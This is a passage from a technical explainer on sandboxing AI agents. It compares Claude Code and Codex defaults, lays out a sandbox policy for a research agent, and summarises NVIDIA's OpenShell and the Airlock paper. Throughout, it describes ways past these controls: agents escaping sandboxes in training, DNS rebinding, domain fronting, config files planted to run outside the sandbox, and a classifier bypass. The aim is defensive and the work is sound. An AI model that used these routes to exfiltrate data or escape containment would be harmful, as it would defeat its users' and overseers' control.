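Attackers have found ways past most of these layers. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which agents escaped containers and virtual machines through bugs and misconfigurations, and a study that found vulnerabilities in gVisor's network code. It also cites an October OpenAI report of agents escaping several different sandboxes during training.

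Strong isolation doesn't help if the developer gives the sandbox access to what it should protect. For example, a virtual machine with the user's home folder shared and an open network connection protects the user's keys less well than a Landlock rule that excludes them.

### Limits on files, network, credentials and time

A command run by an agent can damage files, plant new ones or steal data from files it can read. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox by default lets commands write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added, but lets them read nearly the whole computer, including files that hold credentials. A programming agent may need such broad read access because compilers and other tools read files from many places. A research agent rarely needs it, so its sandbox can leave out the user's files altogether.

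File limits and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic warns that without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out the user's SSH keys, and that without file limits, it could alter the system to give itself network access.

A sandbox can control the network by removing the command's own connection and leaving one way out, through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox. In Claude Code on Linux, this works as follows:

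1. The command starts in a separate network space that has no connection to the user's network.
2. Environment variables direct programs to the proxy. A program that ignores them can't connect at all.
3. The proxy checks the host name in each request against the allowed and denied domains.
4. The proxy looks up the name and refuses the connection if it leads only to certain local addresses, such as the user's own machine or the address where cloud servers obtain their credentials.

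The last check is necessary because a domain's owner chooses which address its name resolves to. Before version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy connected to whatever address an allowed name resolved to. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a similar check in Codex but cautions that it doesn't eliminate DNS rebinding, in which the domain's owner changes the address between the check and the connection. To prevent that, the software would have to connect to the exact address it had checked.

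A list of allowed hosts has other gaps. Claude Code's proxy normally doesn't decrypt traffic, so it relies on the host name the command supplies. In domain fronting, a command names an allowed host when it opens the connection, then uses the encrypted request to reach a different host on the same provider's servers. Many allowed sites also accept uploads from anyone. If the policy allows github.com, a hijacked command may be able to upload stolen files to the attacker's project.

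It's best to keep credentials out of the sandbox, but some commands need one to log in to a service. Claude Code can give the command a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real credential in requests to approved hosts. The proxy has to decrypt traffic to do this, so the user must turn decryption on. A hijacked command can't read the credential directly, but it can still use it in any request the proxy lets through. A server might also repeat the credential in its reply, as Abdollahi and colleagues point out for a similar system.

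Users have to set up these protections themselves because Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to hide. To hide a secret inside a longer file, the user supplies a pattern that matches it. If the pattern matches nothing, the command can by default read the whole file, including the secret.

Limits on time, memory and processor use stop a hijacked command from exhausting the machine or mining cryptocurrency for days. They do little against theft, since sending a stolen key to an attacker takes less than a second. The software that enforces a time limit has to run outside the sandbox, or the command could stop it.

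openblox (2026), a small open-source project for running model-written code, applies several such limits by default. It caps processor use, memory and the number of processes. Its containers run under gVisor without administrator rights, have no network connection and can't change their system files, and openblox removes them when they are idle. The project is still a pre-release, but its defaults are a sensible starting point for a research agent.

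### Defaults in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code and Codex take opposite approaches to sandboxing by default. The table gives the defaults for Claude Code as of version 2.1.285 and for Codex running on the user's own machine as of June 2026.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at first start | Off | On |
| Where commands can write | The project folder, a temporary folder and folders the user adds | The current folder and temporary folders, or nowhere if the folder has no version control and the user accepts the recommended setting |
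| Network | No hosts at first, and each new one needs approval | Off |
| When a command needs more access | Claude may ask to run it outside the sandbox | Codex asks for approval |
| Files in writable folders that stay protected | Claude Code's settings, shell startup files, editor settings, parts of `.git` and others | `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` |

For Claude Code, every row except the first describes the sandbox when it is turned on. Without the sandbox, a user in auto mode relies mainly on the classifier that Friendly Fire bypassed, and any command the classifier approves runs with the user's full rights.

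Claude Code can run commands unsandboxed even when the sandbox is turned on. By default, it does so if a required package is missing or the computer runs Windows without its Linux subsystem. Claude may also retry a command outside the sandbox after the sandbox blocks it. If a rule already allows the command, the retry runs without a prompt. Otherwise, the user must approve it in Manual mode, and the classifier must approve it in auto mode. The `failIfUnavailable` setting makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start, and setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false disables the retry. Neither setting affects commands that the user has listed as exceptions.

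Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. The tools that read files and fetch web pages follow permission rules instead, so a sandbox rule that blocks shell commands from reading a file doesn't block the file-reading tool. MCP servers and hooks run with the user's full access. To restrict all of these together, Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container or in Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which applies the same operating-system limits to an entire program.

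The main risk in Codex comes from turning on network access for commands, which users may need to do. Commands then have unrestricted outbound access unless the user also turns on a separate proxy feature. The proxy blocks every outside destination until the user adds rules to allow some.

OpenAI's Codex also has options that suit research. By default, its web search uses an index of stored results instead of live pages, which gives an attacker less opportunity to plant new text. OpenAI still advises treating the results as untrusted. Full access mode switches the search to live results. A user can also start Codex in a mode that only reads files and never asks for more access, so an attacker can't use planted text to trick the user into granting it.

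Codex's cloud version runs each task in two phases. The setup phase installs the software the task needs, with access to the network and any secrets the user configured. Codex removes the secrets before the agent phase starts, and the agent works offline by default.

### Files written inside the sandbox and run outside it

The route described earlier, in which an agent writes a file that other software runs later, also works from inside a sandbox:

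1. A hijacked command writes a file in a folder that it is allowed to change.
2. The command ends without having broken any rule.
3. Software outside the sandbox, such as an editor, a version-control program or the agent itself, loads the file as part of its own configuration.
4. That software runs a program that the file names, with the user's full rights.

The weakness is that software outside the sandbox trusts the project folder. The folder usually contains both the material an agent works on and the settings for the tools that open it. If the sandbox lets a command change the whole folder, the command can change the settings too.

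Anthropic deals with this by blocking sandboxed commands from writing to certain files, even in folders they can otherwise change. These include Claude Code's settings, agent definitions and hooks, the settings folders of two code editors, shell startup files, and Git hooks. Users can't exempt any of these files, but they can turn off file isolation entirely.

Some of the entries guard against indirect versions of this attack. Git treats a folder as a repository if it contains certain files, and then reads settings from it that can name programs to run. A command could therefore add those files to an ordinary folder, and Git could run an attacker's program when someone later uses it there. Claude Code blocks changes to the files involved and, on Linux, deletes some of them if they appear while a command is running. If a protected file doesn't exist yet, a rule against changing it may not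 stop a command from creating it. On Linux, Claude Code therefore puts an empty read-only file in its place until the command finishes.

OpenAI's list is shorter. Codex makes `.git` and the `.agents` and `.codex` folders read-only. OpenAI says the protection for `.agents` and `.codex` applies when the folder exists, which leaves open whether a command could create a missing one.

Settings that come with a downloaded project cause a related problem, because an attacker may have written them before the agent started. Until version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, a project's settings could turn unsandboxed retries back on after the user had disabled them, but Claude Code now follows the user's setting. A project could also redirect sandboxed traffic to another proxy on the same machine, which bypassed Claude Code's own domain rules. Claude Code now ignores the redirect if the user or an administrator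 has locked the relevant settings, but otherwise still accepts it.

Like a blocklist of commands, these protections cover only what the vendor thought of, but any program or build file in a project might run later. If a hijacked command edits the build file and the developer then runs the build command in a terminal, the attacker's code runs outside the sandbox. Anthropic similarly warns that a user who exempts Docker Compose, a tool for starting containers, from the sandbox also lets Claude write the file that specifies what Docker Compose starts.

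A research agent can avoid most of this because it has no reason to work in a folder that other software treats as a project. A developer can give it an empty folder for its results and make sure that nothing runs from there.

### A policy for a research agent

Suppose a user asks whether a drug's measured effect shrinks in larger trials. The agent has to find the trials, download their data and fit a statistical model. The first two steps need network access. Only the last step needs a shell, and it can run without network access or credentials. The developer therefore uses two components in separate sandboxes, and a software controller moves files between them.

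| | Browsing component | Analysis component |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Search, fetch a page, save a file | A shell with Python |
| Mounted files | None of the user's | This job's downloads, read-only |
| Space for writing | A download folder of up to 2 GB | 1 GB of scratch space in memory and a results folder of up to 100 MB |
| Network | The public web, through a proxy | None |
| Credentials | None, because the proxy adds the search service's key | None |
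| Limits | 500 pages, 20 MB per page, one hour | 2 processor cores, 4 GB of memory, 128 processes, 15 minutes |
| Disposal | Deleted before the analysis starts | Deleted when the analysis ends |

The numbers are starting points for a developer to adjust to the task. The software that calls the language model stays outside both sandboxes, along with the model provider's key. Only tool calls go into a sandbox, and only their results come out.

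Open-ended research needs more sites than a list of allowed sites could cover, so the browsing component's egress policy restricts the kind of request instead. The proxy allows only requests that retrieve a page, refuses local and private addresses, limits the size of each reply and records every address requested. A requested address can still carry data out, so the developer's main protection is to keep private material away from this component. If hijacked, the component could reveal the user's question and the pages it had read, but not private files.

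With Docker, a common program for running containers, the developer could start the analysis component like this:

```
docker run --detach --rm --name job17 \
  --runtime=runsc --network=none --read-only \
  --user=1000:1000 --cap-drop=ALL \
  --security-opt=no-new-privileges \
  --cpus=2 --memory=4g --pids-limit=128 \
  --tmpfs=/scratch:size=1g \
  --mount type=bind,src=/jobs/17/papers,dst=/data,readonly \
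  --mount type=bind,src=/jobs/17/results,dst=/out \
  analysis-image sleep infinity
```

The second line selects gVisor, removes the network and makes the container's system files read-only. The next two deny administrator rights and any way to regain them. The container receives only the two folders named near the end of the Docker command, and none of the passwords or keys in the user's environment variables. The analysis agent's shell tool can run commands only inside this container. The Docker command doesn't limit the size of the results folder, so the developer puts that folder on its own small disk volume. It also doesn't set a time limit, so the controller kills the container after 15 minutes, and Docker then deletes it.

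The policy also sets the order of the two phases. If both components ran at once, a hijacked command could write data into its results, the agent could pass those results to the browsing component, and the browsing component could send them out in a web address. This would matter most if the user had added private data to the analysis. Deleting the browsing component before the analysis starts prevents this, but it also means the analysis can't request a missing paper by itself. The user has to approve another search, and a new browsing component receives only the approved search terms.

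### What a hijacked command could still reach

Suppose one of the downloaded data files contains planted text, and it leads the analysis agent to run the attacker's script.

| What the script tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Read the user's SSH keys or saved passwords | Fails, because the container doesn't contain them |
| Send data out, directly or through DNS | Fails, because the container has no network connection |
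| Alter the downloaded papers | Fails, because the folder is read-only |
| Use up the machine's memory or start thousands of processes | Stops at the container's limits |
| Install a program to run again tomorrow | Fails in the container, which Docker deletes, but the script can leave a file in the results folder |
| Falsify the statistics | Succeeds |
| Print further instructions for the agent | Succeeds, but the agent can act on them only in the same container |
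| Break out through a flaw in gVisor or the kernel | Possible |

The results folder needs the most care, because its contents leave the sandbox. The controller copies out only plain text, tables and images, and rejects everything else, including links and programs. A table can still be dangerous if a spreadsheet program treats a cell as a formula, so the user's software should open it as plain data. The sandbox also cannot stop the user from pasting a planted command from the report into a terminal.

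False statistics are harder to deal with. Rerunning the analysis in a clean container doesn't help if the same hostile file produces the same result, so someone has to compare a few of the figures with the original papers.

If the data is valuable enough to attract an attacker who could break gVisor, the developer can replace the container with a small virtual machine, preferably on a computer that holds none of the user's other files. An escape would still give the attacker this job's data and some access to that computer.

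### How OpenShell divides the work

A policy like this needs a proxy and a controller, and hijacked code must not be able to change either. NVIDIA's OpenShell, software for running agents under enforced rules, includes ready-made versions of both.

In May 2026, NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* described a supervisor that ran inside every sandbox, started the agent as a restricted process and checked its requests. An agent that gained full control of its sandbox could have attacked the supervisor too. NVIDIA's *OpenShell* now describes enforcing the restrictions from outside the agent's workload.

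In the current design, as Abdollahi and colleagues explain it, the sandbox holds the agent and a broker, a small program without special rights that starts the agent. The supervisor runs separately, for example in a second container. When the agent tries to fetch a page, the following happens:

1. seccomp intercepts the agent's attempt to open a connection, and the broker forwards it to the supervisor.
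2. The supervisor checks the request against the policy that the user supplied.
3. If the request needs a credential and the policy allows its use, the supervisor adds the real one. The sandbox never contains it.
4. The supervisor opens the connection and passes the data back and forth.

OpenShell also blocks every network path out of the sandbox except the one to the supervisor. An agent that takes over the broker can therefore send the supervisor false requests but can't avoid the supervisor's check. For some kinds of traffic, the supervisor can let an agent read from a service but not write to it, which suits a research-only role.

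Users set policies and supply credentials through another component, the gateway. Permissions from several sources can together allow more than anyone intended, so NVIDIA includes a tool that uses formal logic to check a policy. The tool either shows that the permissions stay within the operator's limits or gives an example of an action that exceeds them. The result's reliability depends on how well the operator wrote those limits and how accurately the tool models what each permission allows.

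File access is less protected than network access. The broker sets the Landlock rules inside the sandbox, so they depend on the sandbox's kernel. If the sandbox and the supervisor are containers on the same machine, they share that kernel, and an agent that compromises it can reach the supervisor.

### Airlock's separate machine for the supervisor

Researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft presented Airlock in November 2026 to address that problem. It puts the agent and OpenShell's supervisor in two confidential virtual machines on the same computer. It uses Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, a set of processor features that isolate such machines from each other and from the host.

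Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the attacker has already escaped the agent's sandbox and controls the kernel of its virtual machine. The host computer's operating system and hypervisor may also be hostile, and may cooperate with the agent.

The supervisor's machine operates a simulated file system and a simulated message connection for the agent's machine, which has no usable disk or network connection of its own. Every file and network request therefore passes through software that the agent can't modify. The two machines exchange data through memory that the host can't read, and modified firmware lets them signal each other without involving the host.

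If its assumptions hold, Airlock guarantees that:

- the supervisor's file and network policies still apply after an attacker takes over the agent's machine;
- the agent can't read the credentials that the supervisor holds, which the supervisor uses only for requests that the policy allows;
- the host can't read or alter what passes between the two machines;
- the agent can't change the record of its file and network requests.

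Airlock also sends the record to an outside ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones, so earlier entries remain intact even if an attacker later takes over the supervisor's machine as well. The attacker could hide at most the last few seconds of activity. That activity could not include a new encrypted web connection, because Airlock opens each one only after the ledger has recorded it.

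Everything else depends on the supervisor's machine, which has its own Linux kernel and has to process whatever the agent sends it. Abdollahi and colleagues also trust the processor and its firmware. They don't claim to prevent every hidden channel between the agent and a cooperating host, and they exclude physical attacks, denial of service and the misuse of services that the policy allows. For example, an agent with permission to upload to a website could still upload the wrong file, and Airlock would record that it had connected.

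### What Airlock costs

No commercial processor with these Arm features was available when the researchers built their prototype. They used an emulator to check that it worked, and measured its speed on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a low-cost development board, with the missing features simulated in software. The speed figures are therefore approximate, and the researchers expect lower overhead on processors that have the features.

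| Measurement | Comparison system | Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Signal between two virtual machines and back | 38.5 microseconds, through the host | 9.9 microseconds |
| 64-byte message and reply | 35.3 microseconds | 30.9 microseconds |
| 256 KB message and reply | 171.8 microseconds | 374.5 microseconds |
| Throughput between agent and supervisor | Two processes in one machine | 51% to 70% lower |
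| Small writes directly to disk | One machine with its own disk | 13% lower throughput, 14% longer delay |
| Small writes that must each reach the disk before the next | One machine with its own disk | 35% lower throughput, 2.5 times the delay |
| Average agent task | 85.7 seconds | 91.4 seconds |
| The same, with the outside ledger | 85.7 seconds | 95.0 seconds |

The loss of throughput probably matters little for web research. Even the slowest result, 4.1 gigabits per second, exceeds the 2.5 gigabits per second that the board's network card can carry, so the channel between the machines shouldn't be the bottleneck for a large download. The paper's summary puts the loss of file performance at under 15%, which is true of most of the tests but not of the writes that had to reach the disk one at a time. A database might make such writes constantly, but a research agent that saves papers would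 make far fewer.

The last two rows come from 12 tasks that OpenClaw, using GPT-6.1 Sol, performed six times in each arrangement. Waiting for the model took more than 70% of the time, which hides much of the delay Airlock adds. The number of steps also varied between runs, and the disk-heavy tasks finished 4% sooner with Airlock only because the agent happened to take fewer steps. Local processing time per step, which excludes the model and outside services, is a better measure. Airlock increased it by 28%, from 1.54 to 1.97 seconds.

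The ledger adds about a quarter of a second to each new encrypted connection. The test tasks opened 14.6 such connections on average, mostly to call the model, so the ledger added 3.8 seconds per task. The delay would be longer for a research agent that visits hundreds of sites, although a minute or two would probably be acceptable in an hour-long job.

All the comparison systems except the one for signalling ran in a single confidential virtual machine on the same board. The results therefore measure the overhead of moving the supervisor into a second virtual machine, but exclude the overhead of switching from an ordinary container to confidential hardware. The researchers measured only performance, so their argument that Airlock is secure is based on their analysis of the design, which attackers have not yet tested.
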